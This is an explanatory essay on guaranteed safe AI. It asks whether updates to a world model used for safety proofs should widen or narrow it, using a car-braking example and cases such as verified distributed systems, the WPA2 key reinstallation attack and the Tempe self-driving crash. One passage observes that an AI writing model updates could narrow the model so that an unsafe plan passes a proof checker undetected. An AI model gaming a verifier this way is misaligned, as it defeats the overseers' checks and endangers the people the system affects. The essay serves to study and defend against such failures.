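# Whether a safe update to a world model should widen or narrow what the model allows

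## World models, certificates and program refinement

In research on provably safe AI, a world model is a mathematical description of what the environment may do in response to an AI system's actions. Before running a plan (a program, policy or controller), engineers use the model to try to prove that nothing the environment may do will lead to an accident. They have to replace the model when they measure something more precisely, find a mistake, or move the system to a place with different roads and weather, and they still need to be able to trust the proofs afterward.

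Programmers have long followed a rule called refinement, under which a new version of a program may do only what the old version allowed. The rule works very well for programs, but it is less clear that it suits world models, because nobody can change the world to match a model the way a programmer can change a program to match its description.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which is a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

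Their case starts from the limits of testing, which can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users bypassed its precautions within a day. A proof covers all cases, including those nobody thought to test. It needs a world model because an output alone seldom reveals whether it will cause harm. Whether a braking command is safe, for example, depends on the car's speed, the road and what is ahead. Without a world model, a verifier can relate inputs only to outputs, not to the outcomes people mostly care about.

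Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is easy, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore let a powerful AI system that they do not trust search for the proof. The checker does not protect against a bad world model. If the model leaves out ice, the checker will accept a valid proof that a car stops in time, even though the car will slide into the obstacle on an icy morning. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that their proofs cover every possible execution of the behaviour they modelled but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

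Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe AI system (Definition 3.1) sets a requirement for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an assurance that holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add in brackets that these effects should be "if feasible conservatively overapproximated".

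An over-approximation of reality is a model that allows everything reality can do, and perhaps more. If a plan is safe in every case the model allows, it is therefore safe in reality too. The extra cases can make safety harder or impossible to prove, but any proof that covers them still holds in reality.

Nobody knows how to write a model of a human being that is both accurate and readable, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose using nondeterminism. The model contains a set of things the person might do, with no claim about which of them is likely, and the verifier has to establish safety for each one. For example, a model in which a pedestrian may either step off the kerb or stay put is easy to write, and it is correct whichever the pedestrian does.

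The words "if feasible" leave a lot open, though. The authors grade approaches to world modelling from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5, where the safety specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 5 amounts to using the widest possible model, and few useful plans would satisfy the specification under it. At level 1, developers train a black-box simulator, and a simulator trained to give its best prediction is not an over-approximation.

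Level 4 calls for models formally verified as "sound abstractions" of physical law, a condition the paper defines in a footnote. The condition is *f*;*a* ≼ *a*;*g*, where *f* is one step of the real system, *g* is one step of the model, *a* translates real states into the model's coarser vocabulary, and the semicolon means "followed by". Leaving probabilities aside, this means that any result reachable by letting the real system take a step and then translating is also reachable by translating first and then letting the model take a step. The model therefore has a counterpart for every step of the real system, and may also allow steps with no real counterpart.

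### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backs this line of work with £59m. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the ultimate goal of the theory projects is to "formally model and soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains. When the programme began in 2024, it also had the political aim of using a successful demonstration to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a checking stage that lets a plan through when it comes with the required guarantee.

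That aim has become less prominent. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said it had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary skills to arrive by default. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann redirects the £18m set aside for that team to tools, and judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models, all under version control. Its first field of application is cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

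The move to cybersecurity changes the environment but not the logical position. In autumn 2026, ARIA was offering teams £2.5m to £3.5m each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants. A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. It is a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues list it as one in their example of translating code from one programming language to another. The proof establishes nothing about attacks that the threat model leaves out. Ammann expects that as the search for proofs scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will have to audit these carefully. Changes to the assumptions deserve the same care, since each change alters what all later proofs establish.

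### Models as sets of behaviours

In the formal appendix of Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If we ignore the probabilities, the model gives a set of possible next states, and applying it repeatedly gives a set of possible histories. A behaviour is one such history of the system and its surroundings, so in the basic case we can treat a model as the set of behaviours it allows. The safety specification is the set of acceptable behaviours. Proving a plan safe means showing that every behaviour the world model allows under that plan is in the acceptable set.

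Computer scientists used this picture long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) specify a system by the set of behaviours it permits, each a sequence of states. They say that one description implements another if the second allows every externally visible behaviour that the first allows. Because only externally visible behaviour counts, the implementer is free to arrange the inside differently. Jim Saxe illustrates this at the front of the paper with a customer who orders a circuit and receives a sealed brick containing a different one. The customer cannot detect the swap as long as the brick never produces signals that the ordered circuit could not have produced.

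Refining a description means replacing it with one that allows no behaviour the old one forbade. *Programming from Specifications* (Morgan, 1990) introduces the idea with square roots. A client asks for a program that sets *y* to a square root of *x*, provided *x* is not negative. For *x* = 4, this specification permits both 2 and −2, and the client cannot know in advance which the program will give. The programmer then writes code that always takes the non-negative root, which rules out −2.

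Suppose that someone had already proved, from the specification alone, that for this input *y* never lies further than 2 from zero. That proof had to cover both roots, so it covers the one that remains. The argument is the same for any safety property. If the new behaviours all lie among the old ones, and the old ones all lie among the acceptable ones, then the new ones are acceptable:

new ⊆ old ⊆ acceptable, and therefore new ⊆ acceptable.

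Nobody has to redo the proof or look at the code again. Morgan treats refinement as improvement from the client's point of view, and the client can now rely on *y* being non-negative.

A program that also sets *y* to 0 whenever *x* is negative does more than the client asked for, but it is still a refinement. The specification places no requirement on negative inputs, so it allows any result for them, and even allows the program to run forever. Setting *y* to 0 rules out all the other possibilities, so the set of behaviours shrinks here too.

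*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) defines program Q as a refinement of program P when "any specification satisfied by P is satisfied by Q also", so users can rely on Q for everything P guaranteed. It also states a theorem that if Q refines P, replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines the larger program. This makes the rule practical on a large scale, because a team can improve one piece at a time and keep everything it has proved about the whole. In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) build programs this way, through steps that must each preserve the correctness of the previous version.

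The programmer was entitled to drop −2 because the programmer decides what the code does. That reason doesn't apply to a world model, which describes things that no one on the team decides. This is a reason not to use the same rule for every formal model in a library, though whoever maintains the library would understandably want to.

### A car that has to stop in time

Dalrymple and colleagues include self-driving cars among their applications, and a simple braking example can test the rule. A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. At a point fixed by the plan, it brakes at full strength, slowing at a constant *b* m/s². It stops after 10/*b* seconds at an average speed of 5 m/s, so it covers 50/*b* metres. The general formula *v*²/(2*b*), which Mitsch and colleagues also use in their robot models, gives the same distance for *v* = 10.

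The engineers can give only a range for *b*, because it varies with the tyres, the load and the state of the road. For comparison, UN Regulation 13-H, a braking standard for passenger cars, requires a mean deceleration of 6.43 m/s² in its dry-road test, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the engineers' first world model, *b* may take any value in [4, 8]. In reality it always lies in [4.5, 7.5], but the engineers cannot be certain of that.

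Each value of *b* gives one behaviour, so the first world model allows stopping distances from 6.25 m, at *b* = 8, to 12.5 m, at *b* = 4. The distances that can really occur, roughly 6.7 m to 11.1 m, all fall within this range. The model is therefore an over-approximation, and any safety proof based on it also holds on the road.

In one plan the car starts to brake 10 m before the obstacle, and in the other it starts 12 m before. The safety specification requires the car to stop before it reaches the obstacle. With the first world model the verifier can certify neither plan, since at *b* = 4 the car would need 12.5 m. The verifier is right not to certify the 10 m plan, because on the real road the car hits the obstacle whenever *b* is below 5. The 12 m plan always works on the real road, with almost a metre to spare, and the engineers lose it only because their model includes braking weaker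 than any that occurs.

Suppose a new set of brake tests gives them the occasion to revise the model. A colleague proposes a different range for *b*, and the plans the verifier passes will depend on that range. Someone trained in refinement would accept the proposal if it allows no value that the old range excluded. Someone thinking of Definition 3.1 would worry first about values that the old range covered and the new one does not. Must the new range lie inside the old one, or must it contain it?

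## Why a narrower world model lets more plans pass

A safe update doesn't strictly have to widen or narrow the range. The new range has to contain every value of *b* that occurs on the road, and how it compares with the old range matters only insofar as it bears on that. Engineers can compare the two ranges on paper, which is enough to justify a widening, but to justify a narrowing they have to take measurements on the road.

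### When a certificate carries over to reality

Let *P* be the set of histories in which the system follows the plan, whatever its surroundings do. Let *M* be the set of histories that the world model allows, *R* the set of those that can really happen, and *S* the set that the safety specification accepts. Under the plan, the model allows the histories that lie in both *P* and *M*, so a certificate establishes that

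*P* ∩ *M* ⊆ *S*.

What the engineers would like to know is that *P* ∩ *R* ⊆ *S*, the same statement with reality in place of the model. Suppose the model is an over-approximation, so that *R* ⊆ *M*. Then any history in both *P* and *R* is also in both *P* and *M*, and therefore

*P* ∩ *R* ⊆ *P* ∩ *M* ⊆ *S*.

So the certificate carries over because *M* contains *R*, even if nobody knows *R* exactly. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to car brakes. It requires that at every moment the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the real brakes can reach. This condition is weaker than one that compares whole histories, but it is enough when the specification is a list of outputs to avoid at each moment.

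A model must include every real behaviour if certificates are to carry over to reality for every plan and every specification. Suppose that *M* leaves out one real behaviour, *r*, which can happen under some plan, and that the specification forbids only *r*. The plan passes because *M* does not contain *r*, but *r* can still happen in reality. A specification that forbids a single behaviour is artificial, but the missing behaviour may well be a crash, which any sensible specification would forbid.

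For one particular plan and specification, a weaker condition is enough. Given the certificate, the plan is safe in reality exactly when

*P* ∩ *R* ⊆ *M* ∪ *S*,

that is, when every real history the plan can bring about is either in the model or acceptable anyway. The certificate takes care of the histories in the model, and the others do no harm. A model that omitted all braking stronger than 7 m/s², for example, would be good enough for the obstacle ahead, since stronger braking only stops the car sooner. It would not be good enough for a specification about the car behind. Dalrymple and colleagues leave room for this when they ask a world model to cover only the effects that are relevant to the specification.

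The weaker condition is awkward to rely on, though, because the engineers have to know that the missing behaviours are harmless and check again for every new plan. Knowing this takes nearly as much knowledge as adding the behaviours to the model. For a model that many people will use for many plans, *R* ⊆ *M* is the condition to aim for.

### What an update does to the old certificates

Now replace *M* with a narrower model *M*′, so that *M*′ ⊆ *M*. Every old certificate holds for the new model as well, because

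*P* ∩ *M*′ ⊆ *P* ∩ *M* ⊆ *S*.

This argument makes refinement convenient for programs, and it is equally valid for world models. But it doesn't involve *R*, so the certificates would still hold after any narrowing, even one that removed most of what really happens. A narrower model gives the verifier fewer cases to check, so every plan that passed before still passes, and some that failed may now pass.

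If narrowing leaves the model with no behaviours, every plan passes, because *P* ∩ *M*′ is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every *S*. Even a plan to drive into the obstacle without braking would be certified.

Engineers can write an empty model by accident. They often write a model as a list of constraints, and each constraint they add removes behaviours. If one engineer adds *b* ≥ 6 after tests on a dry track, and another adds *b* ≤ 5.5 after tests on a wet one, no value of *b* satisfies both. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which is about using AI to turn ordinary mathematics into machine-checkable form, reports an accident of this kind in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions from optics. The formal statement seemed faithful to the original when it was translated back into ordinary language. A review of the proof then found that two of the statement's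 hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

That case led to an automatic check. The checker replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. Engineers could test a world model the same way, by replacing the specification with one that no behaviour satisfies. If a plan still passes, the model allows no behaviour under that plan. The check takes little effort and is worth having, but it catches only this extreme case and would miss a model that allows just one behaviour.

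Models that allow only one behaviour are common, because a conventional engineering model predicts one course of events for each set of inputs. Lützow and colleagues fitted one such model to six brake tests that differed in temperature and in whether the brake disc was dry, wet or corroded. Its mean squared error in predicting brake pressure was more than seven times that of any model fitted to one test alone. A certificate based on it would apply to a course of events that none of the six tests followed closely. The researchers then added enough uncertainty to the model for its predictions to enclose all six tests, and these predictions also enclosed two further tests that had been held back.

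When software teams re-run their old tests after changing a program, there is a fair chance that a test will fail if the change broke something. Re-running the old proofs after narrowing a world model gives no such protection, because they all still pass even if the narrowing was wrong. A formal proof that the new model refines the old one doesn't help either. It shows only that *M*′ ⊆ *M*, but a library needs to check that *R* ⊆ *M*′ before it accepts an update to a world model.

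This matters more if AI systems write the updates. Narrowing the model is the easiest way to pass a plan that is hard to prove safe, and the proof checker cannot detect a bad update because every resulting proof is valid.

Widening has the opposite effect. If the old model covered reality and *M*″ is wider, then *R* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *M*″, so we know without measuring anything that the new model covers reality too. But a plan may lose its certificate, because the verifier now has to check extra cases and the plan may fail in one of them.

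A plan that fails in this way may still be safe. *Refining Model Checking by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1999) gives algorithms that compute an over-approximation of the states a program can reach and compare it with the set of safe states. If the over-approximation fits inside the safe set, the answer is "true". Otherwise it is "unknown", because the real program may never reach the states that fall outside the safe set.

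If the old model covered reality, a plan that loses its certificate when the model is widened is as safe as it was before. But the engineers presumably widened the model because they had begun to doubt that it covered reality, and in that case they can use the lost certificates to identify which plans to recheck.

### Four ranges for the same brakes

In the braking example, the car needs 50/*b* metres to stop. The longest real stop is 11.1 m, which we assume happens on a wet road. It helps to add a more cautious plan to the two that brake 10 m and 12 m before the obstacle. This third plan brakes 13 m before it, and is useful because the original range certifies it.

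| Range for *b* (m/s²) | Longest stop | 10 m plan | 12 m plan | 13 m plan | Covers reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 8], the original | 12.5 m | not certified | not certified | certified | yes |
| [3, 8], wider | 16.7 m | not certified | not certified | not certified | yes |
| [4.4, 8], narrower | 11.4 m | not certified | certified | certified | yes |
| [6, 8], much narrower | 8.3 m | certified | certified | certified | no |
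| [4.5, 7.5], reality | 11.1 m | unsafe | safe | safe | |

With the range widened to [3, 8], the verifier still rejects the 10 m and 12 m plans, but it also rejects the 13 m plan, which leaves almost 2 m to spare on the real road. This doesn't directly hurt anyone, but it is a nuisance, and if it happens often people will stop using the verifier.

Narrowing to [4.4, 8] shows why narrowing can be useful. The range still includes the real values, with a small margin at the lower end, and the engineers' 12 m plan rightly passes.

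Now suppose the colleague ran all the new brake tests on a dry track, never saw a value below 6, and proposes [6, 8]. In this model the car following the 10 m plan stops with 1.7 m to spare, so the verifier certifies the plan. On the wet road the car needs 11.1 m. When it reaches the obstacle, its speed squared is 10² − 2 × 4.5 × 10 = 10, so it hits at about 3.2 m/s, or 11 km/h.

The same bad model also certifies the 12 m plan, which is safe. The model omits the wet-road histories, but under this plan they all end with the car short of the obstacle, so the weaker condition *P* ∩ *R* ⊆ *M* ∪ *S* holds. A team that used only the 12 m plan could work with the range [6, 8] for years and notice nothing wrong. The model becomes dangerous when someone else, reassured by its record, uses it for a plan that brakes later, a pattern seen in real accidents.

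Both ranges refine [4, 8] and keep the certificate for the 13 m plan, so the engineers need evidence about brakes and roads to tell the good narrowing from the bad one.

For the basic case, then, widening keeps a sound model sound, and narrowing is sound only if the narrower model still covers reality.

| | Widening | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| If the old model covered reality, does the new one? | Always | Only if the update removed no real behaviour |
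| Do the old certificates hold in the new model? | Not always | Always |
| What is at risk? | Certificates for plans that are in fact safe | The safety of plans that pass only in the new model |
| How do the engineers find out? | A proof fails when they re-run it | A measurement or an accident contradicts the model |

Widening a model cannot reduce its coverage, but it repairs an unsound model only if it adds every real case the model left out. Widening [6, 8] to [5.5, 8] still leaves out the wet road, and the 10 m plan still passes.

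Lützow and colleagues build much the same asymmetry into their rules for updating a brake model. Their model includes a set *W* of possible disturbances and modelling errors, and a larger *W* gives wider predictions. When new measurements arrive and the brakes have not changed, the new *W* must contain the old one. When engineers have changed a part but have no measurements of it yet, they enlarge *W* by a margin based on judgement, and they have no statistical guarantee until they get the data. *W* may shrink only when the system has changed and there are new measurements of it. Even then, the new set must contain *λW*, a scaled-down copy of the old one. The factor *λ* expresses how far the old measurements still represent the system, and ranges from 0, which means starting afresh, to 1.

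More data about the same brakes can widen the model but never narrow it, because *W* was already the smallest model that enclosed the earlier data, and no measurement can show that something already observed is impossible. More data can narrow the range [4, 8], which began as a cautious guess with room to spare on both sides. Changing a part can also narrow the model, because *R* itself changes, and a model of the new brakes doesn't have to cover what only the old ones did.

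### Proofs about a model and facts about the world

Some critics think that all the difficulty lies in showing that *R* ⊆ *M*, and that proofs do little to help. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the guaranteed safe AI approach has only moved the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time directly on threat modelling, asking what they are worried about.

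The objection is much older than guaranteed safe AI. In 1985 Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether we could sleep more easily if our computer systems could be proven correct, and answered no. In a reply, Peter Ladkin explains Smith's reasoning that designers begin from a model of the problem, and mathematical verification does not address how that model relates to the world. Ladkin considers Smith's conclusion drastic.

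People who work on verification accept the premise. UnCoVerCPS's *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, from a project on verifying control systems, describes proofs as "only relative to the model that was used" and treats checking that the model matches the system as a separate task. André Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) likewise asks engineers to show that they chose the right model and built it correctly. The derivation above has the same limit, since *P* ∩ *M* ⊆ *S* places no constraint on histories outside *M*.

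The proof may still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. An engineer who approves the 10 m plan after testing it on a dry track also assumes that the wet road is no worse, and probably hasn't written that assumption down.

A theorem in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that some such assumption is unavoidable. Engineers have a simulator of a robot and a few measurements of the real machine, and they want to certify a fixed sequence of commands before running it. If the sequence takes the robot into a situation with no measurements nearby, two different machines can fit all the data perfectly and yet behave differently there by an arbitrarily large amount. A method that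 is sound for both must decline to certify the sequence or return a prediction too wide to be useful, unless it assumes a limit on how quickly the simulator's error can change from one situation to the next. Measurements can refute an assumed limit if two neighbouring ones differ by too much, but they cannot establish that it holds where nobody has measured.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, methods calibrated on data alone sometimes kept giving narrow predictions after the real trajectory had left them, like the range [6, 8] on the wet road. Their proposed method did not certify in those cases. It also stops certifying as soon as its prediction leaves the region where the assumed limit applies, so a plan cannot pass merely because the model has no information about where that plan leads.

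Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that if AI systems can become capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI system could plan very well with a model that is right nearly all the time, whereas a certificate that holds without exception needs a model that leaves out nothing relevant.

They also show how to account for doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an *ε* of one in ten thousand gives a lower bound of about 90%, and one in a million gives 99.9%. The guarantee therefore depends on *ε*, and carelessly narrowing the model increases *ε* without changing the proof.

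Hatfield-Dodds's proposal is closer to this approach than it sounds, because a threat model is itself a world model. The disagreement is over where effort is most useful. He is right that if most of the doubt is about whether *R* ⊆ *M*, a stronger proof does nothing to reduce it. But the proof lets engineers address that doubt once instead of separately for each plan. Once they are satisfied with the range for *b*, they can certify a hundred plans without checking what happens in wet conditions for each one.

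Developers can also keep checking the model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and handing over to a trustworthy backup system if any appear, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. ModelPlex, a method described in Platzer's overview, uses monitors to check that the system's actual behavior fits the safety-critical part of the model, so that the safety proof applies to the current run. For learned world models, *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the prediction error from live observations and correcting the safety estimate to match. Uncorrected, such errors can make a safety filter too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions.

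Monitoring can expose a bad narrowing that no proof would catch. A reading of 4.5 m/s² is consistent with the range [4, 8] but immediately contradicts [6, 8]. Whether the reading comes in time depends on the plan. If the car doesn't brake hard until 10 m before the obstacle, it gets this reading too late to stop.

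## Cases where the environment model was too narrow

Engineers have made the same mistake in real systems as the fictional colleague who tested brakes only on a dry track. Some of those systems had machine-checked or published proofs. The proofs held for their models, and the failures came from behavior of the environment that the models left out.

### Verified servers on an unreliable network

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The proofs cover the protocol by which the servers coordinate, but not the "shim layer", a small amount of ordinary code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. In the proofs, the shim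 layer and everything beyond it are part of the environment, and the developers had to make assumptions about how that environment would behave.

The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in a protocol, although they spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs, and mature systems without proofs have many of them. So the proofs had done a good deal of work. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, and these are some of the expectations behind them:

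| What the developers expected | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network delivers each packet once | A packet arrives twice | Chapar overwrites a new value with an old one |
| The network loses no packets | A packet disappears | Some Chapar clients never see an update |
| The disk writes a log entry completely or not at all | A crash leaves half an entry | A Verdi server crashes each time it tries to restart |
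| A file that won't open doesn't exist | The operating system returns a temporary error | Verdi answers as if nothing had happened before the crash |
| A packet can be any size | The network protocol has a size limit | Verdi stops answering clients when another server has fallen about 2,500 requests behind |

Chapar has a proof of causal consistency, which means that a client who can see an effect can also see its cause. In the researchers' test, client A stores an old value and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivers A's first packet a second time, and a server applies it again. Client C, who uses that server, can read "Reply" but finds the old value where "Request" should be. The algorithm's designers had assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's developers ran it over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose or duplicate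 packets.

Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading code and by running the systems under a fuzzer, a program that makes the environment misbehave in ways the operating system permits but rarely shows. It duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. Their tools detect every shim-layer bug except one, in which Verdi runs out of stack memory when another server has fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashes is verified and its logic is correct, but the proof did not account for memory.

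Developers can repair a gap of this kind in two ways. They can widen the model to include lost packets, then change the protocol until the proof goes through again. Or they can change the environment itself. For lost packets, Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the shim layer should acknowledge packets and resend missing ones, so that the verified part gets the reliable network its proof assumes. In the earlier notation, this shrinks *R* until it fits inside *M*, and the old proof then applies unchanged.

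The faulty interface code was typically a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs, and its developers had proved that its messages always fit into a packet. Three research prototypes are too few to establish a bug rate for verified software in general, but the results suggest looking for bugs in the interface code.

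### A Wi-Fi proof that left out repeated messages

WPA2 is the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point (the router, in most homes) exchange four messages and use them to derive a fresh session key. In 2005, researchers proved that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret and confirms both sides' identities. Others proved that the encryption itself is secure as long as no nonce repeats under the same key. A nonce is a number meant to be used only once, and in WPA2 it is a counter that goes up with every packet.

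The handshake then survived for years without a serious attack other than password guessing. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* describes one that needs no password. When the laptop receives message 3, it installs the session key, which resets the counter to its starting value. The laptop confirms with message 4 and begins to send encrypted data. An attacker positioned between the two sides blocks message 4. Receiving no reply, the access point sends message 3 again, as it would if the radio link had dropped a message. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. It now encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, and the attacker can use the repetition to decrypt them. With some of the ciphers that WPA2 permits, the attacker can also forge packets.

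The attack does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the session key or impersonates either side during the handshake. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key or that messages can arrive again. In a talk on the attack, Vanhoef (2017) adds that researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption secure separately, but never in combination. The encryption proof relied on nonces not repeating, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensures this.

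Vanhoef came upon the problem in code, by asking what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Windows and iOS 10 turned out to resist this version of the attack because they ignored a repeated message 3, in violation of the Wi-Fi standard. By breaking the rules, their developers had kept real behaviour within the limits of the old proof. (Both systems were still open to a similar attack on another handshake.)

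Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens proposed countermeasures to the attack and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated both their countermeasures and the official one. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built a model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes the encryption as well as the handshake, along with key renewal and a power-saving mode that affects security even though it seems unrelated. The researchers also dropped the usual assumption of perfect cryptography, so an attacker in the model can exploit a repeated nonce.

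Before proving anything, a team needs to check that it has widened the model far enough. Cremers and colleagues first left the countermeasures out of their model and confirmed that the known attacks appeared in it. They then put countermeasures back and proved that some of them are sufficient against these attacks and a much larger class. Their procedure suggests that a good test of a model widened after an accident is whether it reproduces the accident. Widening the brake range only from [6, 8] to [5.5, 8] would fail this test.

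### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software continually predicted where each nearby object might go, and kept to its planned path as long as no prediction crossed it. This check had the same structure as a safety proof, although nobody had proved the vehicle safe.

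According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from the woman's measured movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. Instead, it classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. So for several seconds it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, both of which would have left the vehicle's path clear.

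The vehicle had room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 74 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and took about 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so it needed roughly 42 m to stop. If its prediction had included the possibility that the pedestrian would keep walking, it would have had ample warning. Instead, it detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when stopping in time would have required braking harder than its limit.

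The missing behaviour was one of several failures. The developers had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm. It relied on the human operator during that second but did not alert her. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The Wi-Fi researchers of 2005 could fairly say that they had not thought of repeated key installation, but Uber's staff had encountered jaywalkers. The company's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally saw people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it. To correct the model, Uber needed to build what its operators already knew into the software, which required no new measurement.

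After the crash, the developers changed the software so that it can predict a crossing anywhere on the road and keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The first change clearly widens what the model allows, with the usual drawback that the software must now allow for pedestrians who were going to stay on the kerb. False alarms were already a concern before the crash, and the company gave them as its reason for the one-second delay.

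### Assumption mining

In these cases people left out a behaviour by oversight. Some algorithms remove behaviours deliberately because the system cannot handle them. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) describes one such algorithm, which builds on earlier work on "mining" assumptions about the environment.

The engineer starts with a specification and a description of the moves open to the system and its environment. The algorithm treats the system and the environment as players in a game, which the system wins if it meets the specification whatever the environment does. A winning strategy for the system is a controller that engineers can use. If no such strategy exists, the environment has a counterstrategy, which is a strategy that can always force a violation of the specification.

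1. It lays out the counterstrategy as a graph, in which the nodes are situations and the edges are moves, and marks the situations where the specification fails.
2. It looks for a cut, a set of edges that together block every route from the start to a failure. Among the cuts that lie at least *T* steps before any failure, it takes the one with the lowest total cost, where the costs reflect how undesirable it is to interrupt the system at that point.
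3. For each edge in the cut, it adds an assumption of the form "in situation *a*, the environment will not do *b* next".
4. It tries again to find a controller, and goes back to step 1 if the environment can still win.

In Seshia's example, car A must keep car B in sight, but a third car, C, may pull forward and block the view. No controller can prevent this. With *T* set to one step, the algorithm returns a three-part assumption. Each part rules out one combined move by B and C in which C pulls forward.

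The algorithm narrows the model so that the controller can be certified. It rules out those moves because they defeat the controller, regardless of whether real drivers make them. The assumption is obviously false of real traffic. A controller certified under it has the same standing as the 10 m plan certified under the range [6, 8].

Seshia intends the assumption as something for the car to monitor while it drives, not as a statement about traffic. The car must be able to check it from its own sensor readings with little computation, and it must fail at least *T* steps before the specification does, so that there is time to react. It should also be the weakest assumption that meets these conditions, so that the model stays as wide as it can while still letting a controller exist.

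Suppose that the original model *M* covers reality, and that *A* is the set of histories that satisfy the mined assumption. The certificate now establishes only that

*P* ∩ *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *S*.

To rely on the plan, engineers need evidence that the histories that actually occur under it lie in *A*. Failing that, they need a monitor that detects when *A* is about to fail and a fallback that keeps the system safe from then on. They have to prove the fallback safe in *M* without using *A*, because it will run exactly when *A* is false. They also have to rule out a controller that causes the environment to violate the assumption, since such a controller formally meets the specification.

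In Seshia's example the fallback is a human driver, as it was in Tempe. How well a handover works depends on how much time it allows and on the state of the person taking over. The Tempe operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

People can also derive such assumptions by hand, but it is easy to make mistakes. In another of Seshia's examples, a self-driving car passes a line of slower cars at 20 m/s and can stop within 40 m. By Seshia's figures, it stays safe if the nearest of the slower cars moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. These limits assume that the car stops in 2 seconds, but at constant braking its average speed is 10 m/s, so covering 40 m takes 4 seconds. The other cars would have longer to drift across, so the limits should be stricter. The example is only an illustration, and no result depends on it. But a verifier that used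 the same 2 seconds would accept the looser limits, and a monitor set to them would raise the alarm too late.

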